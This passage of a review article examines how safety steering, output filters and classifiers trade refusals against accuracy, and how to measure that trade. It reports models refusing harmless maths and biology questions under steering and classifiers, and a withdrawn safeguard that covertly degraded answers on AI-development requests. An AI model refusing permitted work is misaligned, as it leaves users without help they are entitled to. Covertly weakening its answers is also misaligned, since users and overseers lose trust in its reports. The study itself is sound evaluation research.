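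Llama 3.1 8B lost accuracy more abruptly. With its better refusal feature clamped to 2, it refused 77% of unsafe prompts, up from 60%, and scored 76.6% on GSM8K, down from 78.9%. At 3, it refused 82% and scored 7.1% on GSM8K. The clamp scales of the two models are not comparable. A developer who tuned the clamp by refusals alone could easily set it high enough to cause such a drop in accuracy.

### Steering only when a prompt looks unsafe

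The last row of the Phi-3 table reports conditional steering, in which the program steers the model only on prompts that a classifier flags. The model refused 86% of unsafe prompts, compared with 96% under constant steering and 58% without steering. The rate was lower than under constant steering because the classifier missed some unsafe prompts. Conditional steering kept 73% of the gain in refusals of unsafe prompts and avoided 92% of the MMLU loss, since most of the harm from constant steering had been on prompts that did not need it.

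The classifier came from the same team as the Wild Guard prompts, so it probably did better on them than it would on unfamiliar ones. A developer with a good classifier could also return a standard refusal to every flagged prompt. Steering improves on this only if it handles wrongly flagged prompts better than a refusal would. At a clamp of 12, the model still answered about a third of safe prompts, but presumably with the reduced accuracy that steering causes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering borderline prompts, where the classifier is unsure. A lower clamp would make more sense for those prompts.

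Steering only on selected prompts can reduce accuracy more than steering on every prompt if the prompts are selected badly. Sheng and colleagues tested constant steering on three models, along with CAST, which steers only when a prompt's activations resemble those of known malicious prompts. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Setting | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
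| Unsteered | 81% | 96% | 79% |
| Constant steering | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| CAST | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 84% | 95% | 79% |

CAST misclassified the maths problems as malicious prompts, and the models refused them. Yet it allowed 76% to 94% of the harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the failure. Refusals probably don't explain all the losses under constant steering. Qwen still answered 72% of the XSTest prompts, and it seems unlikely to refuse plain arithmetic more often than questions about killing a computer process.

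AlphaSteer replaces the yes-or-no gate with a matrix Δ, and adds λΔh instead of λr. Sheng and colleagues collect activations from harmless prompts and find the directions in which those activations have almost no component. The matrix responds only to those directions, so a harmless prompt produces a steering vector close to zero. They fit the matrix so that malicious prompts produce approximately r. AlphaSteer blocked 92% to 98% of attacks, compared with 99% to 100% for constant steering and 67% to 81% for CAST. A kind of harmless request missing from the sample could still trigger steering.

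A newer model showed the same pattern with smaller losses. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) suppressed features that supported a harmful answer and boosted refusal features in Qwen3.5-4B-Base. With steering always on, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 40.0% to 35.1% on GPQA. When a gate turned steering on or off based on the prompt's features, the scores were 49.9% and 40.0%, and the rate of harmful answers was 26.7%, compared with 26.3% when steering was always on.

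Ding and colleagues also tried an adapted version of O'Brien and colleagues' method on disguised harmful requests. Harmful answers fell from 90% to 65%. But the model openly refused only 2% of the requests, and 19% of its outputs were degenerate text, so part of the apparent gain in safety came from incoherence.

### Why another benchmark found almost no loss in reasoning

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this. Across five steering methods tested on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning scores typically changed by less than 2 percentage points. Social behaviour changed more, by over 10 points on Llama and about 5 on the other two. This category includes sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user says) and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. In the worst case, performance in this category fell by 76%.

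The most important difference is probably the direction of steering. Siu and colleagues removed refusal to see how easily a model could be made to comply with harmful requests, and they also steered against hallucination and bias. They left out steering toward refusal because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything. A model solving equations has little refusal to remove, so removing it changes the activations much less than clamping it to a high value. For example, if the activations on a maths problem have a refusal component of 0.3, removing it changes them by 0.3, while clamping it to 12 changes them by 11.7.

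Siu and colleagues also limited side effects in advance by discarding any setting that moved the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than 0.1 nats on average, and by capping the strength at 3 for methods that add a vector. Without the 0.1-nat filter, changes in untargeted behaviour often more than doubled. O'Brien and colleagues chose their feature for its effect on refusals and set no such limit.

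The choice of models explains less, since Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies. The tests may matter more. Siu and colleagues' main reasoning tests were multiple choice, and in O'Brien and colleagues' trial, the clamp that reduced Llama's GSM8K score to 7% left it with 53% on MMLU, which is also multiple choice. Nobody has varied all these factors separately, so we don't know how much each contributes to the gap. But the small losses in *SteeringSafety* are no reason to expect small losses from steering toward refusal.

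### Truthfulness and refusal

An assistant can refuse because a request is dangerous or because it doesn't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) estimates an activation direction for each kind of refusal. Adding either direction generally made models refuse prompts they would otherwise have accepted, and the choice of direction affected the reason they gave. The effect on refusals was strongest in Llama and weakest in Gemma. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds that a single direction can control safety refusals, but even five together don't reliably capture refusal in general. A safety direction is therefore a poor way to get a model to admit that it doesn't know an answer.

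Steering toward refusal may also interfere with truthfulness. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3 8B away from false answers rather than toward refusal. They first trained a very small add-on to make the model give false answers, which yielded a "hallucination direction", and then steered the model in the opposite direction. AdvBench and StrongReject are sets of harmful requests.

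| Strength away from hallucination | TruthfulQA | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Two existing methods for improving truthfulness made the model more truthful but also much less likely to refuse, and the rate of harmful answers rose. To find out why, Mahmoud and colleagues disabled the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, one at a time. Some of the heads that supported false answers also supported refusals, and steering toward truth weakened them. When they disabled the 20 heads with the most overlap, harmful answers rose sharply.

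This is reasonable evidence that the two behaviours share components. The last test is weaker evidence than it seems, because disabling heads chosen partly for supporting refusal should weaken refusal whatever else they do. The experiment also doesn't show that strengthening refusal makes a model less truthful. O'Brien and colleagues found that refusal steering lowered TruthfulQA scores, but it lowered MMLU and GSM8K scores more, which looks more like general damage than a specific conflict between refusal and truthfulness.

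The link doesn't always run in the same direction either. In a November 2026 audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues studied directions for character traits such as hallucination and sycophancy. Their main method adds the direction while fine-tuning a model on data that shows the trait, so that the weights shift less toward the trait, and removes the direction afterwards. With the hallucination direction, the success rate of attacks fell from 61% to 22% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 72% to 4% on Qwen2.5 7B. Here a measure against hallucination strengthened refusal, but the fine-tuning data probably weakens refusal on its own, so the steering may only have prevented that damage.

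MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points as the strength varied, and coherence held steady, so neither measure would have revealed the change in refusals. This method acts during training, so its results are weak evidence about steering a finished model. Tang and colleagues also subtracted the directions during generation, but there they measured only the trait and coherence. Coherence stayed above 89% in five of six cases, but fell to 40% when they steered Llama against hallucination at full strength. Each result comes from a single run.

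### Disagreeing with true statements

Steering can also produce falsehoods directly. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (June 2026), Buchan built a direction from the difference between Llama 3 8B's activations when it disagreed with users and when it agreed. Adding this direction should make the model less sycophantic. Buchan presented the model with both sides of each topic, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round", whereas most tests would check only whether it stops endorsing users' opinions.

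Steering nearly eliminated agreement on topics where the model had endorsed both sides, such as whether cats or dogs are better. It also reduced agreement with well-established facts by 20%. The model already rejected the false statements, so a test that used only those would have missed this drop. Agreement with the true statements fell from 100% to 70% under a neutral prompt at half the steering strength.

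Polite agreement and factual agreement were distinguishable in the model's activations, but the steering direction overlapped almost equally with both. Detecting a distinction inside a model doesn't guarantee that a simple vector can act on it. The facts covered only six topics, and the same method barely reduced sycophancy in Mistral 7B, so the 20% figure may not apply to other models. The experiment tested agreement, not refusal, but a refusal direction is computed by the same kind of subtraction, so it should also be tested on both the behavior it targets and the behavior it should leave unchanged.

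### What carries over to logit-level methods

The sizes of these losses don't carry over to methods that act on output probabilities, because a clamped feature alters every token of every answer, while a filter changes the probabilities only when it finds a match. Internal steering can also weaken shared attention heads, which a token ban cannot do. A logit-level classifier can still confuse safety with something else, as toxicity classifiers did with African-American English, but that confusion comes from its training data.

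The lesson about timing probably does carry over, since Hu and colleagues' contrastive decoding also did far less damage when it ran only after an alarm. Output-level gates can fail as CAST did, so developers need to test them on ordinary work such as arithmetic as well as on prompts that sound dangerous.

Logit-level methods are easier to audit than activation steering. The program has the original probabilities at each step, so it can record every token it changed, and a person can check whether "toxic" became "mild". With activation steering, a developer has to run the unsteered model as well and compare the two to see what changed.

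## Evidence from deployed products

Users never see the answer that steering replaced, so most evidence on commercial products comes from developers' documents and from failures obvious enough for users to notice. The well-documented filters in GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude mostly hide an answer, stop it or pass the request to another model. Only Claude has a documented case of steering, which Anthropic withdrew within days.

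### Copilot's filter for public code

In June 2022, GitHub gave Copilot users the option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring spacing. Unlike MemFree, its research counterpart, the filter hides the whole suggestion, so it can't turn a correct function into a wrong one, but it can leave the programmer without a suggestion.

That November, GitHub's *Preview* (2022) acknowledged that blocking doesn't suit every use. In August 2023, GitHub began testing an alternative, code referencing, which shows the matching suggestion along with every public repository that contains the same code (GitHub, 2023). Businesses still had a reason to keep blocking, because the filter qualified them for GitHub's indemnity, a promise to cover certain legal claims. GitHub later extended the indemnity to code referencing. Some Copilot products have no blocking mode and only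 show references, according to GitHub's *Find matching code*.

GitHub's *Code referencing* puts matches to public code at less than 1% of suggestions. The share is probably much higher for standard files, which look alike in every project. *Disabled “Suggestions Matching Public Code”*, samqbush's personal page of advice for programmers whose employers block matches, warns against just asking Copilot to generate a pom.xml, a common settings file for Java projects. Adding "without using public code" to the request doesn't help. The page recommends asking for the file without two of its main sections, then adding each section separately. This is one person's advice, so it can't establish how often programmers have this problem, but it shows that the filter can interfere with routine work.

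### Names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, ChatGPT stopped partway through answering "Who is David Mayer?", erased the text and displayed an error message, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A 404 Media reporter got the same error with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley (*Not Just 'David Mayer'*). Willison (2024) lists three more names: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

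OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and fixed the problem. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that several of the other names still triggered the error. OpenAI declined to comment on individual cases.

Outsiders could work out where the fault lay but not why OpenAI had listed each name. Willison notes that the errors affected the consumer apps but not the OpenAI API, which developers use. This suggests that the cause was a filter in the apps rather than the model's training. Many of the people on the list had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. Hood, an Australian mayor, settled with OpenAI out of court over ChatGPT's false claims about him. IFLScience's *ChatGPT won't say the name David Mayer* reports that other users suspected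 requests under European privacy law, but that Zittrain said he had not made one.

Because the filter matched names, it also blocked information about other David Mayers, including a British theatre historian, and it blocked true statements about Hood as well as false ones. But it didn't add false information, and users knew they had lost an answer. If OpenAI had banned the name's tokens and let the model continue, ChatGPT might have given someone else's name, and users might not have noticed.

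### Refusal rates for Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that check requests and answers against a written set of rules, and can stop an answer while Claude is writing it. An early prototype refused too many harmless requests, according to Anthropic's announcement post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The accompanying paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), tested an improved version on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

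Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.38% as additional refusals of harmless queries, but the sample came from ordinary traffic, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of production traffic. It used one-fortieth of the computing power of an earlier classifier that Anthropic took as a baseline. Part of the reduction came from linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to the model's activations.

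These low rates are good evidence that a classifier aimed at a narrow set of dangers rarely interrupts ordinary users, but they don't measure how badly each interruption affects the user.

### One model with and without safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, which allows a more direct comparison. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5, the public version, has additional classifiers for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5, which is for vetted partners, lacks the relevant safeguards.

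According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), when one of the new classifiers detects a restricted topic, the Claude apps pass the request to the latest Opus model, which at launch was the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. The API blocks the request and gives a reason, unless the developer has chosen to use a fallback model.

The following scores come from the same document. The two SWE-bench tests involve repairing real software, OSWorld-Verified involves operating a computer, and Terminal-Bench involves command-line tasks.

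| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

The safeguards made almost no difference on the first three tests. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8. Opus scores 5.3 points below Mythos, so the loss should have been about 1.1 points if the affected tasks were typical, but it was 3.7. Chance may explain part of the difference, since the test has only 89 tasks. The classifiers may also have flagged tasks on which Mythos has an unusually large lead, or Opus may do poorly when it takes over half-finished work.

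The replacement for a blocked answer can affect accuracy more than the block itself. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, but 55.56% if refusals count as failures. Anthropic reported 94.1% for Mythos 5. Although these scores come from different testers, they suggest that passing the blocked questions to Opus lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, while refusing them would have lowered it by nearly 40.

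The frequency of interventions also depends heavily on the requests:

| Use of Fable 5 | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use at launch | Sessions with an intervention | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | Tasks that fell back to Opus | About 8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Attempts that fell back to Opus | 20.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Questions blocked | At least 37.6% |
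| Anthropic's tests of deliberate misuse | Conversations that fell back to Opus | Over 50% |

The first figure is from Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*. The GPQA figure is the gap between the two published scores. An average over all sessions is a poor guide to a biologist's experience. Vals AI, a testing company, found that Fable 5 refused nearly every biology and cybersecurity question.

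Anthropic had planned for many of these refusals. It explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it blocked almost all biology queries at launch so that it could release the model sooner. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless requests, such as help interpreting lab results. In August, it reported that the change had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus, and a safety margin still caught some requests that were very probably harmless.

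Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that the company's customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is evidence that the interventions frustrated customers, but it doesn't show that they made Claude's answers wrong.

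### Steering that users couldn't see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that weakened answers without telling the user or switching models when it detected a request for help with building frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes the original description, which lists as possible methods steering vectors (a form of activation steering), parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which trains a small set of additional weights) and changes to the prompt. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

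Researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the safeguard visible. It warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. By June 11, it had changed its documentation to describe a visible fallback to Opus.

Anthropic meant this safeguard to make answers worse, but it also reported that early prototypes unintentionally caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. Since the safeguard altered the model at runtime, these failures are direct evidence that such changes can break a modern assistant's reasoning. Anthropic mentions them only in a discussion of the model's welfare, where it gives no failure rate. It adds that the launched version caused no increase in apparent distress, but this doesn't show whether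 that version reasoned correctly. The prototype failures also don't show that any customer received a false answer.

Customers would have had difficulty telling whether a model was being steered. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes the problem from the position of a developer who trains small models for a travel app. If Claude gives bad advice, the developer can't tell whether the model is confused, the problem has no solution, or a hidden policy has taken effect. Complaints are therefore a poor way to estimate how common steering is, because users may blame steering for ordinary mistakes and overlook it when the altered answer reads well.

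Users discovered ChatGPT's name filter because it visibly broke conversations, and they learned about Fable 5's hidden safeguard because Anthropic disclosed it in a 319-page document. If a company steered answers without disclosing it, users might not be able to tell, so the scarcity of documented cases is only weak evidence that the practice is rare.

### Safe completions as an alternative to refusal

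In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions with GPT-5 to try to reduce unhelpful refusals. Its earlier training taught models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. The new training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within limits on its content. If someone asks how to ignite a firework, for example, the model can explain general safety principles and leave out the wiring details.

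OpenAI reported that this approach made answers safer and more helpful, especially for questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and made the remaining unsafe answers less severe. It found these effects when comparing released models and in controlled internal experiments. Because the method changes the model's weights, the results don't show how a filter would affect the same answers.

A partial answer can mislead if it looks complete. A user who receives general advice about fireworks needs to know that the model deliberately left out the wiring instructions. Otherwise, they may assume the advice is enough to proceed safely.

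## How the choice of measure changes the cost that is found

The measured loss of accuracy from an intervention can depend on the test. In CoTaEval, the MemFree filter left Llama 2 7B's MMLU score unchanged but lowered its accuracy on questions about blocklisted articles by 12%. Even on a test that triggers the filter, the average score can fail to show the loss because it includes answers the filter didn't change.

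### Losses that averages hide

If a filter alters 2% of a model's answers, all of them previously correct, and makes half of them false, average accuracy falls by only one percentage point, for example from 80% to 79%. Accuracy on the altered answers falls from 100% to 50%. The drop in average accuracy also depends on how often the test questions trigger the filter. On a test where the filter alters 20% of the answers, again all previously correct, and makes half of them false, average accuracy would fall by ten points.

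Gains and losses on individual questions can also cancel out in the average score. Researchers have studied this most closely in compressed models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call answers "flips" when they change from right to wrong or the reverse while average accuracy stays about the same. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared 1,707 pairs of published test results, each from a compressed model and its original. The two scores were identical in 145 pairs, but in half of these at least 7.2% of the answers had flipped. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

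A filter that rarely intervenes should flip far fewer answers between right and wrong than compression, which changes every logit. But steering, like compression, can also make some wrong answers right by accident, and in the overall accuracy score those gains offset some of the right answers it made wrong.

### How many questions a test needs

A fall from 60% to 57% is large enough to matter, but most of the experiments on steering were too small to detect it reliably. If separate sets of questions go to the steered and unsteered models, the number needed for each is

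n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real fall of this size, at 80%. For accuracies of 0.60 and 0.57, n is about 4,200 questions per model. With 500 questions per model, a common size in these experiments, the test can reliably detect only falls of about 9 points or more.

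Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. This removes the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. The number needed then depends mainly on d, the share of answers that flip:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If steering turns 4% of answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by three points, and a test needs about 430 questions to detect the fall. If 20% of answers change between right and wrong and accuracy still falls by three points, the test needs about 1,700.

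Random sampling also causes flips, even without steering. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran an unmodified 7-billion-parameter model twice on 40 hard mathematics and programming problems. On 22% of the problems, one run was correct and the other was not. Averaging over several answers to each question reduces this noise. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

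Finding no significant loss in a test doesn't show that there is none. To show that two models are equivalent, a researcher has to choose a margin in advance and show that the difference is smaller. Singh estimates that it takes about 2,160 questions to show that a typical compressed model is within two points of the original on MMLU, and four times as many to show that it is within one point. Singh also audited 16 published claims of equivalence, and none came with a margin stated in advance.

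### What each measure misses

Perplexity penalises unusual wording, however good it is, which helps explain why raters in one detoxification trial preferred the text with the higher perplexity. It can also reward bad text: Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, found that repeated passages lower it and that punctuation can change it greatly. One of Kaplan's modified models produced a looping, nonsensical answer with a perplexity of 1.15, compared with 1.24 for the normal answer. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) also reports that perplexity didn't match ratings of coherence under activation steering. Perplexity computed from the base model's own probabilities cannot detect the effects of reranking, as in the trial by Xu and colleagues on tweets.

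Multiple-choice tests can miss a filter's damage, as MMLU did in CoTaEval, and can also be misleading about steering that is always on. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested a published refusal direction. With steering, the model chose refusal much more often when it had to pick A or B, but it did not refuse more often when it wrote freely. For sycophancy, steering had an effect only in free text. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that in 12 of 288 sets of matched answers, at least one answer was still unfinished at the 4,096-token limit, a failure that a one-letter answer cannot reveal.

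Some researchers measure how similar the steered answer is to the original. Einbinder and colleagues converted both answers to lists of numbers that represent their meaning and computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. This measure counts a harmless rewording as a loss, but it may hardly change when "toxic gas" becomes "mild gas" in a long answer. Kaplan found that the amount of change can be a poor predictor of the damage. Heavily compressing a model changed its word probabilities more on English prose than on hard problems, but its quality on a seven-point scale fell less on prose (0.46 points) than on hard problems (1.11 points). In an earlier experiment, Kaplan found that replacing a digit with a plausible alternative changed the judged outcome 23% of the time, compared with 3% for a punctuation mark.

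Model judges read the whole answer, so they can detect a wrong digit. On Kaplan's hard problems, the judge never gave a wrong answer one of the top two ratings. But length and style also affect judges' ratings. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, model judges favoured longer answers by 17.3%, compared with 12.9% for people. This bias could raise the rating of a steered answer padded with warnings.

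A judge also tends to accept a mistake that it would make itself, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found. The risk is greatest when one model both trains the steering classifier and grades the results, as in the value-filter trial. Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel of n is worth as

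n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Their ten small judges had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were individually more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4.

Claim-by-claim fact checking comes closest to measuring truth, but factual precision can rise when a model says less. Suppose an unsteered biography makes ten claims, seven of them true, and the steered version makes three, all true. Precision rises from 70% to 100% while the reader loses four facts. *VERISCORE* (2024) corrects for this with a score called F1@K:

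F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), with R = min(S/K, 1)

P is precision, S is the number of supported claims, and K is the number expected in a full answer. If K is 10, the score falls from 0.70 to 0.46.

Counting supported claims doesn't check whether they answer the question. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), training a model for precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points and also increased the number of supported claims. Yet a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 43.5% of the time, partly because some of the facts were less relevant. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers. Both papers concern training, but the same scoring problem would apply to a steered model that drifts from the question.

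### One method, many results

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) shows most clearly how much the choice of test matters. Sun tested methods meant to make models more truthful, not safety steering, so the results don't show how much a safety filter reduces accuracy or coherence. They are relevant because many of the methods change logits or activations in the same ways as safety steering.

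Sun compared 15 methods across five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The methods included altering logits or activations, changing the temperature, and prompting the model to reason or criticise its own answer. The main score is the share of TruthfulQA answers that are both truthful and informative. One method, TRACE-LD, is a small trained add-on that adjusts the logits of Llama 3 8B. The table shows how five choices in the test changed TRACE-LD's measured effect, in percentage points.

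| Choice in the test | Effect with the first option | Effect with the second |
|---|---|---|
| Train the add-on partly on test questions, or only on other data | +7.5 | +1.0 |
| Grade with Llama 3.3 70B, or with Qwen 235B | +1.0 | −21.0 |
| Compare with greedy decoding, or with a temperature of 0.3 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Include refusals, or leave them out | +1.0 | −2.2 |
| Use 100 questions, or all 817 | +1.0 | −2.0 |

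The choice of judge made the largest difference. Even with the same judge, a different grading prompt turned the 1-point gain into a 3-point loss. Simply changing the temperature did slightly better than the add-on, so a researcher who left out that comparison might have credited the add-on with an improvement that didn't require it. When Sun compared only answers of similar length, the 1-point gain halved. The loss on all 817 questions was not statistically significant, so the add-on may have had no effect.

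Some of Sun's figures conflict. The 7.5-point gain came from training data that overlapped with 27% of the test, but another run with about the same overlap lost 1.5 points, so the size of the contamination effect is uncertain. Sun also gives 4.8 points as the smallest reliably detectable effect for both 817 questions and 200. The number of flips in the full test is consistent with that figure for 817 questions. At the same rate of flips, a 200-question test could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more.

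Sun also tested contrastive decoding. As its strength rose from 0.1 to 2, the share of truthful answers rose from 84% to 93%, but the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, and the share that were both fell from 66% to 40%. Scoring only truthfulness would have shown a nine-point improvement, even though the model had mostly become more cautious.

### Designing a fair comparison

A sound test uses the same prompts for every method and runs the unsteered model twice on each prompt to measure the variation from sampling. Kaplan uses this design for methods that speed up models and lists safety filtering among its other possible uses. Researchers should also run the steering software with an empty blocklist or a strength of zero, neither of which should change quality. A similar check exposed two software faults in Kaplan's work that would otherwise have looked like quality losses.

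The methods being compared should also suppress the same share of flagged content. Researchers can run each method at several strengths and compare the losses in accuracy and coherence where the suppression rates match. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of making a model express a chosen concept, most of them at several strengths. Some activation methods beat a simple prompt on a standard benchmark, but any activation method that had a stronger effect than the prompt also caused more side effects on average. The ranking of methods also depended on which side effect was measured, so a single score would not have shown which method was best.

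Researchers need to report results for altered and unaltered answers separately. With a blocklist filter, they can run many prompts and grade only the answers the filter changed. If it changes 2% of answers, 5,000 prompts yield about 100 changed answers, enough to estimate an error rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points. For methods that alter nearly every answer, researchers can instead split the prompts by whether the unsteered answer was acceptable, as Einbinder and colleagues did.

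Graders should count wrong answers, refusals, hedges and admissions of ignorance separately. Amatya and colleagues report that one trained model declined to answer most questions in a factual test, yet its score rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the scoring left refusals out.

In an invented example, two filters remove the same share of flagged content. On 10,000 harmless questions, both alter the same 200 answers, and graders sort those answers into five groups.

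| Outcome | Unsteered | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 160 | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Refusal | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| Hedge | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Admission of ignorance | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Accuracy on all 10,000 questions | 80.0% | 79.2% | 79.1% |

Both filters leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, with A slightly better. A also does better if researchers count only refusals. But A more than triples the number of wrong answers among those it alters, while B leaves that number unchanged. If refusals, hedges and admissions are equally bad, B does less harm whenever a wrong answer is more than about 1.14 times as bad as one of them.

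Counting only correct and wrong answers would understate B's losses. Its accuracy on the altered questions would be 70%, compared with 84% for the unsteered model, although it has lost more than half of the correct answers. B's 30 wrong answers also may not be on the same 30 questions that the unsteered model got wrong. B could have refused 20 of those questions and made 20 new errors elsewhere, which only a question-by-question comparison would reveal.
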